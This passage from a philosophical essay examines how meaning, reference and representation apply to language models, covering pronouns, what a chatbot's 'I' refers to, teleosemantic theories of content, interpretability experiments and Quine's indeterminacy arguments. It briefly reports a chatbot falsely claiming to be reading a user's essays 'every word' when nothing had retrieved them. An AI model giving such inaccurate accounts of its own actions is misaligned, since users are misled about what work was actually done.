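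Pronouns are harder, because their reference changes from one sentence to the next. Stone and Stojnić think that linguistic rules rank the people and things under discussion by prominence, updating the ranking as the discussion proceeds, and that "she" refers to the most prominent female. The ranking depends partly on how clauses relate. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz poked him because of the tickling, but to Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley. As evidence that interpretation follows rules rather than guesses about intentions, they cite the linguist Andrew Kehler's sentence: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People tend to hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although a reader guessing at the speaker's intention would surely choose Thatcher.

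These rules determine a referent only once something settles how the clauses relate. Stone and Stojnić treat the sentence about Phil as ambiguous between two structures, so something must still select one each time the sentence is used. For a chatbot, that would have to be the earlier conversation or a state of the network. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves allow that a user's prompt might settle what "tall" means in the answer. A prompt can do the same for many pronouns and ambiguous words, but not when it fits both readings.

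### Looking for the selection inside the model

Experiments on models are relevant to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise and to Stone and Stojnić's claim that models select words and not just strings of letters. Such experiments can't determine whether meaning requires intentions, because that depends on what people should say about Sita and the quiz contestant.

The claim that "bat" always has the same vector is true only of the first stage of processing, before attention brings in the surrounding words. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that the claim fits older systems such as Word2vec, which gave "bank" a single vector for both its river and financial senses. The clusters that Coenen and colleagues found in BERT come from later stages, where a word's vector varies with its context. This removes one of the main supports for the second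 premise, though it doesn't establish that models have intentions.

Evidence of selection would ideally come from before the word appears. The activation at "bat" arises only after the model has output the word and received it as input, so it may reflect an interpretation of existing text. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues that comes closer to this ideal. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude produced a second line ending in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break and then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin argue that such a feature does much of what an intention does, because it forms before the action, guides it and brings about what it represents.

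The "rabbit" feature is a plan to output a word, whereas Grice requires an intention to make an audience believe something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require less. They describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, and a feature specific to the animal sense of "bat" that made the model output "bat" would come close to that. They would object that vectors have countless possible interpretations, so nothing makes this feature about animals. Stone and Stojnić could use the same feature as evidence of word selection without deciding whether it is an intention.

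An interpreter can also look for cases in which a model has not selected one sense of an ambiguous word. Suppose a user asks for any sentence with "bat" in it and gets "A bat is stuck in the window". The interpreter can run the model many times from that point. If half the continuations mention wings and half mention cricket, the model had probably not selected a sense, and there may be no fact about whether the sentence was about an animal or a cricket bat.

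### What "I" refers to

Kaplan held that a word like "I" has a fixed rule, its *character*, which gives it a referent in each context. The rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is speaking or writing. The speaker doesn't need to have the right person in mind, so someone with amnesia who says "I am cold" still refers to himself. With a chatbot, it is unclear who or what the speaker is. If that were settled, "I" would be one of the easiest words in its output to interpret.

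Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, lists several things that "I" might refer to in a model's output. It might refer to the underlying model, an abstract object made up of an architecture and a set of weights, which is the same in every conversation. It might also refer to a running copy of the model on particular machines, or to something confined to a single conversation, which is inactive until the user types again. Another candidate is the character that developers train the model to present, usually a helpful assistant. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the character can have a mind, while the underlying model only simulates it.

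The choice affects whether some ordinary sentences are true. Two of the sentences below adapt Shanahan's examples. In the first, a user complains about something a chatbot produced in another window.

| "I" refers to | "I never said that" (about another window) | "I suggested that earlier" (after a move to other machines) | "Our interaction will help me to improve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | False | True | False, if new training makes a new model |
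| One running copy | True, unless it served both windows | False | False |
| The conversation | True | True | False |
| The trained character | False, if both windows have the same character | True | True, if developers train on the chat and keep the character |

The running copy is the least plausible candidate, because one conversation may pass through data centres in New York, Texas and California, and a single processor may handle several conversations at once. In Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, Chalmers argued that users talk to virtual entities tied to conversation threads. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post on his view, repeats his comparison with an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart even though machines around the world track it.

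Some services also switch from one model to another during a conversation. Chalmers holds that the thread continues through the switch, so "I suggested that earlier" can still be true. Beckmann and Butlin disagree because the new model can't use the old model's stored internal data and has to process the transcript again with its own weights. If the switch came halfway through Claude's line about the rabbit, the new model might head for a different rhyme. They conclude that the conversation contains two successive minds, which would make the new model's "I suggested that earlier" false.

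*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on how models use the word. The researchers placed identical text in a conversation as the assistant's message, the user's message or a system message (normally the developer's instructions). In 13 of 25 models, the activations for the assistant's version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of those 13 models, and none of the other 12, could also identify the assistant's messages as their own when asked. In six of the seven, the researchers then replaced the part of the activations that carried the difference with its counterpart from the user's version, and the models largely stopped claiming the messages.

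The assistant's message could be text that the model had not generated. A model like this will therefore tend to claim as its own whatever the transcript assigns to the assistant, even if another model wrote it. This fits theview that "I" refers to Chalmers's thread better than the view that it refers to the weights, but it only shows what guides the use of the word. Shanahan doubts that anyone could discover what "I" truly refers to by looking inside a model. He thinks users and chatbots can legitimately switch between referents as the context requires, and sometimes leave the referent ambiguous.

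Shanahan's flexible approach is reasonable as long as an interpreter doesn't switch referents just to make a false sentence true. Often the choice of referent doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. For example, "I am actually reading them—every word" was false whether "I" referred to the weights, the running copy, the conversation or the character, because nothing had retrieved Guinzburg's essays.

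### Whether anyone has asserted it

A sentence can be meaningful and false even if no one has asserted it, like "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" in a quiz with deliberately wrong answers. Stone and Stojnić, as well as Grindrod, separate what an output means from whether the chatbot has performed a speech act, such as asserting or promising. Koch cites Gubelmann, who argues that language models can't yet perform speech acts, and Mallory, who thinks treating their output as meaningful is a useful fiction.

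Even when a chatbot asserts nothing, someone else might be asserting something through it. A railway company plausibly asserts what its departure boards display, because people designed the boards to turn particular data into particular sentences. Stone and Stojnić point out that a chatbot's designers don't decide its outputs in this way, so its sentences don't automatically count as theirs. A bank that uses a chatbot to tell customers about its fees is a different case, because the bank has invited them to rely on the answers. Who asserted an output matters most for blame. Guinzburg could call ChatGPT's output false without deciding who, if anyone, asserted it, but to call it a lie she would need someone who asserted it and meant to deceive her.

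### An order for reading an output

Suppose a user in Leeds asks for a story about a cricketer, and the model's first sentence is "I put the bat in the boot."

1. Identify the language and the variety of it. The user writes British English, so "boot" probably has its British range of meanings, which includes the back of a car.
2. Choose the word senses. The request settles that "bat" is the cricket bat. If it had left both senses open, the interpreter could compare continuations or look for a state that selects one of them.
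3. Fill in what depends on context. "I" refers to the narrator, and "the boot" is presumably that of the narrator's car.
4. Ask whether anyone has asserted the result. Nobody has, because it is fiction. If the same sentence had answered the question "Where is my bat?", "I" would have to refer to the chatbot in one of the senses above. None of them could have moved a bat, so the sentence would be false, and the user might reasonably complain to the company that runs the chatbot.

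## Assigning a content to an internal state

An interpreter notices that one direction in a model's activations is active whenever a text mentions cats, and she labels it "cats". The direction might stand for cats, but it might instead respond to pets in general, the word "cat", or the chatty style in which people write about their animals. Chalmers notes that AI researchers often call any internal pattern of activity a representation. He prefers a stricter sense, in which a representation stands for something else, as the symbol "2" stands for the number two. To show that the direction represents cats in this sense, the interpreter needs more than a correlation.

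In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) set out three conditions for a language model's activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. An interpreter can test the first with a probe, the second with an intervention and the third by inducing an error.

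### Information, use and error

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines the relevant kind of information as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the initial uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose half of a set of passages are about cats, and the direction is active on 90 per cent of those and on 10 per cent of the others. The interpreter starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether a passage is about cats. Checking the direction reduces this to about 0.47 bits, so the direction carries about 0.53 bits of information. If a probe can identify the cat passages using activations it was not fitted on, the activations carry at least some of this information.

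Carrying information is a very weak condition for representation. The measure is symmetrical, so the topic of a passage carries as much information about the direction as the direction carries about the topic, yet nobody thinks the topic represents the direction. Yetman also points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed, although it is a map of the streets.

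The second condition excludes the ink, because nobody navigates by it. When an interpreter tests this condition with an intervention, the change in behaviour has to fit the proposed content. Someone who wipes up a spill with the map is using it, but not as a map. If removing the cat direction only makes the model's text less fluent, the interpreter has little evidence that the direction represents cats. The evidence is much better if a story about a cat at the vet's becomes a story about an unspecified pet.

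Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied a test of this kind to features from sparse autoencoders. They calculated from the weights which tokens each feature promotes, rather than labelling features by the texts that activate them. They then set features with a coherent group of tokens to zero and compared the effect with that of removing other features of matched size. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the coherent feature had a larger effect on the score of its main token. But by their criteria, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models promoted a coherent group of tokens. In a Llama model, features in early layers tended to respond to tokens in the input, while those in late layers tended to promote tokens in the output. Of two features labelled "cat", one could therefore respond to the word when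 it has just occurred, while the other makes it more likely to come next.

Harding ties representation to a particular task. Yetman objects that a representation should help to explain behaviour across many tasks, just as a map of Toronto helps its owner get from any point in the city to any other. Even interpreters who keep Harding's definition would do well to test across several tasks. If they have tested the cat direction only on stories, for example, they should also try it on translation and factual questions.

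To test for error, a researcher can look for a passage that activates the cat direction but doesn't involve a cat, such as one about a lynx cub, and see whether the model continues as if the animal were a cat. She can also create the error by adding the direction to the activations for a passage about a dog. If the model then writes that the dog purrs, the later layers are responding as they would to a passage about a cat.

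Yetman doesn't include the possibility of error among the conditions for representation. A map that gets the highways right and everything else wrong will serve a driver who stays on the highways, while someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost. A system can therefore succeed at a task despite misrepresenting something, or fail despite representing it correctly, so failure after an intervention is fallible evidence of misrepresentation. But these cases don't show that a state can represent something without a difference between representing it correctly and incorrectly, because the side streets on the first map are wrong even if the driver never finds out.

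The induced-error test has a more serious limitation. The interpreter counts the lynx passage as an error because she has already decided that the direction means cats. If the direction means small felines, the model made no mistake.

### The horse in poor light

Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous as the disjunction problem. Suppose a model that accepts photographs has a direction that is active for pictures of dogs and also for a picture of a horse in poor light. Most people would say the model has mistaken the horse for a dog. But on the simplest causal theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, whatever causes a state is part of what it represents. This state would then represent dogs or horses in poor light, just as the frog's neural state represented flies or bees, and the model would have made no mistake.

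An interpreter can't always assume that a state represents its most common cause, because some states exist to detect something rare and dangerous. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that a predator detector may work best if it produces many false alarms, since missing a single predator can be fatal. Such a detector represents predators even if rustling leaves set it off most of the time.

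The problem also arises when nobody makes a mistake. If someone's talk about a childhood dog reminds a listener of a childhood cat, the listener's thought is about the cat, even though talk about a dog caused it. Every case is like this for a text-only model, because the immediate causes of its states are always tokens, never dogs or cats.

Another reply is to count only what causes the state in good conditions, which would exclude the horse. But the interpreter has to say which conditions are good without assuming that the state is for detecting dogs. Poor light, for example, would be ideal for a detector of nocturnal animals. She therefore needs some independent fact about what the state is supposed to do.

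### Functions from a history of selection

Biologists make a similar distinction when they say that a heart is supposed to pump blood. It also makes a thumping noise, but hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, and the noise was a by-product. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. If a state can likewise have the function of responding to dogs, its response to the horse is a malfunction, and we no longer have to assign it a disjunctive content.

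Fred Dretske developed this idea from a strict notion of indication. One thing indicates another if, given certain background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells, but not if squirrels learn to ring them. For Dretske, a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and it has that function because some process recruited it to indicate that thing. A state recruited to indicate dogs can therefore be wrong if it later occurs when no dog is present.

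Dretske saw a difficulty with his own proposal. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment they need. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets seem to have misrepresented where the oxygen-free water is, but if their function is only to indicate magnetic north, they worked perfectly. Evolution selected both for indicating north and for indicating oxygen-free water, since the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

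Words play the same role for a text-only model as the magnetic field does in Dretske's bacteria example. The model can detect cats only through words, so whenever training favoured a direction that correlates with cats, it also favoured one that correlates with certain patterns of words. Dretske later argued that a creature can represent the more distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. An interpreter can look for something similar by checking whether the cat direction is also active for the French word "chat", for a description that never names the animal or, in a suitable model, for a photograph. If it is, the direction doesn't stand for just the English word, but it could still stand for a long list of word and image patterns. Barry Loewer made the same objection about creatures, which can learn only a finite number of ways to detect something before they die. A model's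 list is likewise complete when its training stops.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at the consumers of a representation, the systems that respond to it. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter on theories of this kind, illustrates her approach with monkeys that run up trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. Running up a tree is the right response to a leopard and looking up is the right response to an eagle, so the content of the first call is leopard and that of the second is eagle. In a network, the later layers consume what the earlier layers produce. The interpreter can therefore ask what had to be true for the later layers' response to her cat direction to succeed during training.

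Nicholas Shea combines several of these ideas. On his account, a system exploits a relation between its states and the world to perform some task, and a history of selection or learning explains why it performs that task. Correct representation then helps to explain why the system succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. The relation may be a correlation, like the one between smoke and fire, or a structural correspondence, like the one between a map and a city. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines whether structural correspondence could give text-trained models contents about the world. The Llama-2 activations from which a probe can read the locations of places are an obvious candidate. But according to Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, the relation between two activations represents a relation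 between two things only if some operation in the network uses it. Attention is such an operation, because it compares the activations at different positions. An interpreter would therefore have to show that the model uses the distance between its states for Madrid and Paris, for example when it answers how far apart the cities are.

Training can take the place of natural selection in these theories. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, so a pattern of activation tends to persist if it helped to reduce the penalty and to fade if it hindered the reduction. Networks don't reproduce, but Dretske allowed that conditioning can confer functions, and David Papineau allowed that learning can. Developers can also save copies of a network throughout its training, and an interpreter could use these to find out when the cat direction appeared and which predictions improved as a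 result.

### A model without a history

If content depends on history, two systems that are identical now can differ in what their states represent. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (1998) calls this consequence controversial. The usual example is Davidson's Swampman, a perfect duplicate of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman walks and talks like the original, but functional theories seem to imply that he has no thoughts about anything.

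Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained language model that, by an extraordinary coincidence, starts out with exactly the weights of a fully trained one. They accept that the untrained model's states represent nothing. Yet every probe and intervention would give the same results on both models, so an interpreter who found the direction that means cats in the trained model could not determine by experiment which of the two models she had.

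Shea's reply, which Coelho Mollo and Millière adopt, is that a newly formed duplicate has no functions, so nothing makes one of its outputs a success and another a failure. This is easier to accept because even a short period of learning would begin to give its states functions. The theory still has to treat the two networks differently on the first day, when they would give the same answer to every question for the same mechanical reasons. That will seem odd to anyone who wants content to explain what a system does now, but less odd if content is also supposed to explain why the system has the state at all, since only luck explains that in the duplicate.

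Actual models don't raise this problem. When a company copies a model to another data centre, the copy has its weights because training produced them in the original.

### Predicting text, pleasing raters or tracking the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the states of a model trained on text can be about anything outside text, independently of how people interpret them. They call this the vector grounding problem, after Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Harnad gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Vectors related only to other vectors seem to have the same problem.

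Their solution requires a state to carry information about something in the world and to have been selected for carrying it. They consider the first requirement easy to meet. People write text in response to the world, so the text carries information about it. A language model gets that information indirectly, but most people learn about enriched uranium just as indirectly. The second requirement is harder to meet because the most obvious function of a state in a language model is to help predict the next token, and a prediction can succeed even if the resulting sentence is false.

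Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument appeals to the later stages of training. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more truthful one, and developers then train the model to make the preferred answers more likely. States that carry information about the world help produce truthful answers, so training preserves them for that reason. On this view, the states can have content even if the model makes many mistakes, because having content depends on what the states were selected for. Coelho Mollo and Millière report Grindrod's objection that it would be odd for such a marginal procedure to make the difference between having content and lacking it, when models are already impressive without it. They reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, since many simple animals have states with content.

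The reply answers Grindrod, but the argument is weaker where it relies on the judges. If all of them believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour states that lead to "Sydney". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. The bacteria raised the same problem, with the magnetic field in place of the judges' approval. Approval and truth usually go together, and both help explain why the states were selected. When developers instead reward a model for writing programs that pass tests, the programs have to run correctly whatever anyone thinks of them, so there is a stronger case that the states selected are about what the code does.

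Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text might be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network with limited capacity can often predict better by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. This explains why a network might develop states that track situations, but states that track what people *say* about situations would save just as much capacity.

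Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026), reaches a more modest conclusion about a simpler system, an algorithm that produces a vector, or embedding, for each word. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a vector close to the one for "Paris". Mallory applies Millikan's theory to argue that an embedding represents facts about the contexts in which its word appears. He also classes embeddings as what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* explains both describe how things are and direct a response. An example is an alarm call that reports a leopard and sends monkeys up a tree. On Mallory's account, changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what the embeddings represent. If so, the step from "Madrid" to "Paris" corresponds to a difference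 between two sets of contexts, and the interpreter need not mention the cities.

This is the most plausible reading of such embeddings, because the system learned them only by predicting which words occur near each other, and facts about contexts are enough to explain its success. The same may not be true of every state in a larger model. The activation for a word in a chatbot depends on the whole conversation so far, and the chatbot's training usually rewards more than prediction.

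An experiment by Patel and Pavlick shows how hard it is to establish that a model's internal states are about things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite it as a case of a task whose standard of success lies in the world. As Yetman describes it, the researchers gave a model sixty examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the pairings were random. The researchers then rotated the whole colour space, so that the codes went with different names but the relations among the colours stayed the same. The model scored 36 per cent, as well as it had with the correct pairings, so the examples in the prompt were setting the standard of success. The result is good evidence that the model used relations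 among colours, but much weaker evidence that its states were about the colours themselves.

An interpreter can best distinguish the candidate functions by looking at cases where they would have different effects on the state. If most texts repeat a popular myth that experts reject, a state with the function of predicting text should match the myth, and a state with the function of pleasing raters should match whatever the raters believed. Only a state selected for tracking the facts should match the experts' view, and even then the interpreter would have to check that the model hadn't simply learned to predict what experts write.

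### The Othello network

In the most discussed case, from 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on records of the board game Othello. Each record was a list of moves such as "A4, E6, B3", with no information about the board or the rules. Yetman reports that the best version of the network produced legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained it again without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range. Its moves were still legal 99.98 per cent of the time, whereas a network that had only memorised games would have failed on the missing quarter.

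The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc. Simple linear probes did badly, and more complex ones did well. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work with different categories, because the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent. This makes sense for a network that has to predict moves for both sides, since the rules are the same for each. The original labels were nearly right, since "black" and "mine" apply to the same discs whenever it is black's turn and differ only when it is white's.

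Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the activations, changing a square from "yours" to "mine", and the network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. This meets Harding's second condition, because the change in behaviour fits the content. It also comes close to meeting the third, because the activations now encoded a board that the moves so far had not produced, and the network's predictions went wrong in just the way that a mistake about that square would explain.

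Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that prediction alone selected these states for tracking the board. The evidence is strong, but limited in what it shows about the world outside text. In Othello the list of moves determines the position, so every fact about the board is also a fact about the list. A program generated the games behind the near-perfect scores by choosing legal moves at random, so nobody had played them on a physical board. The experiment shows that a network can represent a structure that is never explicit in its input, but not whether it could represent something that the text leaves open or gets wrong, as text about cats and capitals often does. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction alone to select such states only in limited domains.

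### From Austin to Sacramento

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They broke the model's activations down into features, using a method related to the sparse autoencoder, and traced how the features influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated a group of features that the researchers labelled "Texas". This group, together with features for capitals, promoted the answer "Austin".

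The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and replaced them with the features that played the same part when the question was about a city in California. The model answered "Sacramento", although the sentence was unchanged and still mentioned Dallas.

Swapping the Texas features was more informative than only suppressing them would have been, because the swap produced the particular answer predicted from the labels. If suppression had made "Austin" less likely, it would have left open how the features contributed to the answer. The swap also counts against the model having merely memorised an association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin". The features can't be detectors of the word "Texas", since that word wasn't in the sentence. At least for this task, they meet both the information condition and the use condition.

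An interpreter who thinks the features stand for Texas should expect the swap to also change answers about the state's governor, neighbours and coastline. Rhee (2026) argues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that reference depends on a whole pattern of distinguishing, explaining, correcting and returning to a topic, rather than on a single link between an expression and an object. On that view, the question about capitals tests only a small part of what it would take for the features to refer to Texas.

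The swap also leaves open whether the features are about the US state or about what people write about it. Nearly all texts are right about state capitals, so both readings predict "Sacramento". If Texas moved its capital to Houston after the model was trained, the model would still answer "Austin". If the internal states behind that answer are about Texas, they would now be wrong, but if they are about the training texts, they would be as accurate as before.

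Even if the first reading is correct, the model cannot detect the mistake by itself. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes having content from being able to detect and repair new errors. The latter requires a live source of evidence. With access to a search engine, the model could use evidence about Houston to correct its answer, though its Texas features might not change.

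## Choosing between interpretations that fit the evidence equally well

An interpreter who concludes that some features stand for Texas has to consider whether another reading would have passed the same tests. Quine developed this problem for human speakers in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unfamiliar language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, she tests her guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions, and the speaker says yes when another rabbit appears and no when an owl does.

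A second translator suspects that the speaker's community talks only about parts of things, so he proposes "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of one, and the speaker's answers support both translations equally well. The first translator might point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, that seems to favour whole rabbits, because the ear and the foot are different parts. But she must first translate the speaker's words for "is the same as", and her rival can take them to mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to improve on this kind of test. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a rival can always adjust the rest of his translation to fit, though the result may be very odd.

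Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained an image classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares such a system to Quine's translator, because it has to work out what people call "wolf" from examples that don't separate the animal from the snow. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, use both the classifier and Quine's translator to argue that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can have shared values.

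People who interpret the classifier are in the translator's position too. Ribeiro and colleagues made it bad on purpose to find out whether people would notice. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. Only 12 mentioned the snow as something the classifier might be using, but 25 did after seeing which parts of each image had influenced the prediction.

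The parallel with the rabbit is imperfect, however, because we can tell a wolf detector from a snow detector with a photograph of a husky in snow, and could tell a snow detector from a detector of light backgrounds with one of a husky on pale sand. No photograph could show a rabbit without showing undetached rabbit parts, so photographs could not separate those two interpretations.

### Three claims about rival interpretations

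Demichelis treats the inscrutability of reference and the indeterminacy of translation as the same problem. Quine came to distinguish them, and both differ from the underdetermination that the classifier illustrates.

Underdetermination means that the evidence so far fits several interpretations, one of which may still be right. Someone who has seen only the 20 training photographs and the classifier's correct answers to them can't yet tell whether its label "wolf" tracks wolves or snow, though there is a fact about which it tracks.

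The inscrutability of reference is the claim that no fact determines which things a speaker's individual words refer to. "Gavagai" could be translated as "There's a rabbit" or "There are undetached rabbit parts". Both sentences are true on exactly the same occasions, and the translations differ only in what they take "gavagai" to refer to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, Quine thought this claim had a "trivial proof".

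The indeterminacy of translation concerns whole sentences. Quine held that two translations of a language could be equally correct even if they disagreed about what a sentence says, so that it might be true on one and false on the other. His argument begins with two theories of the world that fit every possible observation but differ in their theoretical parts. A translator could match all of a speaker's observation sentences, such as "It's raining", with sentences of her own and still attribute either theory to the speaker. Quine thought that nothing would make one attribution correct rather than the other.

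The argument has a gap, because a good translation should preserve the links among sentences as well as the links between sentences and observations. Links among sentences make someone who accepts one sentence more likely to accept another. Robert Kirk made the related objection that the argument works only if matching observation sentences settles everything there is to settle about translation, and that anyone who grants this has already accepted indeterminacy. Late in life, Quine himself called the claim about whole sentences a "conjecture".

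Davidson gave an example in which a sentence is true on one interpretation and false on another. Suppose someone applies "blue" to emeralds and other things that most people call green. An interpreter can take her "blue" to mean green, which makes "That emerald is blue" true, or take it to mean blue and attribute to her the false belief that emeralds are blue. Davidson thought nothing in the world decided between these options. In practice, the rest of her speech would often help an interpreter choose. If she also says that "blue" light has a shorter wavelength than "green" light, for instance, it is harder to maintain that she has merely swapped the words.

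### Three cities and a shift of reference

Quine's proof of the inscrutability of reference can be given without his rabbit example, using a language with three names and three predicates for talking about three cities. The table gives the usual interpretation and another in which every name refers to a different city than it usually does.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
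|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | refers to Paris | refers to Rome |
| "Rome" | refers to Rome | refers to Oslo |
| "Oslo" | refers to Oslo | refers to Paris |
| "is French" | true of Paris | true of Rome |
| "is Italian" | true of Rome | true of Oslo |
| "is Norwegian" | true of Oslo | true of Paris |

On the shifted interpretation, "Rome is Italian" is about Oslo, and it is still true because "is Italian" is now true of Oslo. "Paris is Italian" is about Rome, and it is still false because "is Italian" is no longer true of Rome. The other seven combinations of a name and a predicate also keep their truth values.

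This works because the shift moves the referents of names and the things that predicates apply to in the same way. Let $r(a)$ be the usual referent of a name $a$, let $E(F)$ be the set of things that a predicate $F$ is usually true of, and let $\pi$ be the shift, which takes Paris to Rome, Rome to Oslo and Oslo to Paris. No two cities shift to the same place, so

$$r(a) \in E(F) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \pi(r(a)) \in \pi[E(F)]$$

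The left side is true when "$a$ is $F$" is true on the usual interpretation, and the right side is true when that sentence is true on the shifted one. Relations can shift too. "Is north of" holds between Oslo and Paris on the usual interpretation, so it holds between Paris and Rome on the shifted one, and "Oslo is north of Paris" remains true. "Some city is Italian" also remains true, although a different city makes it true.

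A change in the facts need not expose the shift, because the shifted predicate can depend on the same facts as the usual one. If Rome became independent, "Rome is Italian" would be false under the usual interpretation. It would also be false under the shifted one if "is Italian" is true of whatever cities Italian cities shift to, since the predicate would then stop being true of Oslo. Davidson's example works the same way. In it, "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Quine suggested mapping each physical object to its space-time complement, roughly everything in space and time apart from the object.

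Hilary Putnam used shifts of this kind in his model-theoretic argument against metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is independently of how anyone describes it, so that even a theory that met every standard people could set might still be false. Putnam argued that such an ideal theory always has an interpretation on which it is true. Some versions of his argument use theorems of logic, but the easiest uses a permutation like the one above. "Cat" might then apply to cherries, as PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains. Putnam wanted to show that realists could not avoid this indeterminacy of reference, which he did not accept himself.

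The causal theory of names gives a good reply to someone who claims that "Paris" might refer to Rome, because the chain of uses behind "Paris" leads back to Paris. Putnam answered that this only adds more theory. The sentence "Names refer to whatever stands at the start of their causal chains" would also come out true under a further shift in what words such as "refer" and "causal" stand for. But a causal theory requires that a name actually have a certain causal history, not merely that a sentence about causal histories come out true. The theory doesn't help with "gavagai", because any causal chain that begins with a rabbit also begins with its undetached parts.

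### Rotating a network's coordinates

A neural network allows a change that looks like the shift of the three cities. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (1, 0), and the next step of the network multiplies them by the weights (3, 1) and adds the results. The output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. If an engineer treats both lists as arrows on graph paper and rotates them a quarter turn anticlockwise, the activation becomes (0, 1), the weights become (−1, 3), and the output is still −1 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3. Rotating only the activation would change the output to 1.

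The same holds for any rotation $R$, in any number of dimensions, because rotating two arrows together does not change their lengths or the angle between them:

$$(Rw)\cdot(Ra) = w\cdot a$$

Suppose an interpreter had labelled the direction (1, 0) "Paris" before the rotation. Afterwards, the direction (0, 1) has the causes and effects that (1, 0) had, so she should move the label to it. The rotation changes the vehicle but not the content, much as saving a document in a different file format does. The permutation argument instead keeps the word "Paris" and changes what it stands for, so two networks that differ only by a rotation don't support the inscrutability of reference. They do show that an interpreter shouldn't attach much importance to the first number in an activation just because it comes first.

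Real networks don't permit every rotation. An engineer can rotate the running total that passes from layer to layer fairly freely, as long as she also adjusts all the weights that read from it and write to it. But the MLP applies a function to each of its internal numbers separately, so rotating the numbers before this step and rotating them back afterwards usually changes the result. ReLU, a common choice of function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the engineer first rotates (1, −1) by a quarter turn, she gets (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). These individual numbers, the neurons, are therefore less arbitrary as units, though she can still swap two neurons together with all their connections. Normalisation steps that subtract the average of an activation's numbers also rule out some rotations.

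These restrictions can help an interpreter decide which vehicles to examine, but they can't tell her what a vehicle stands for.

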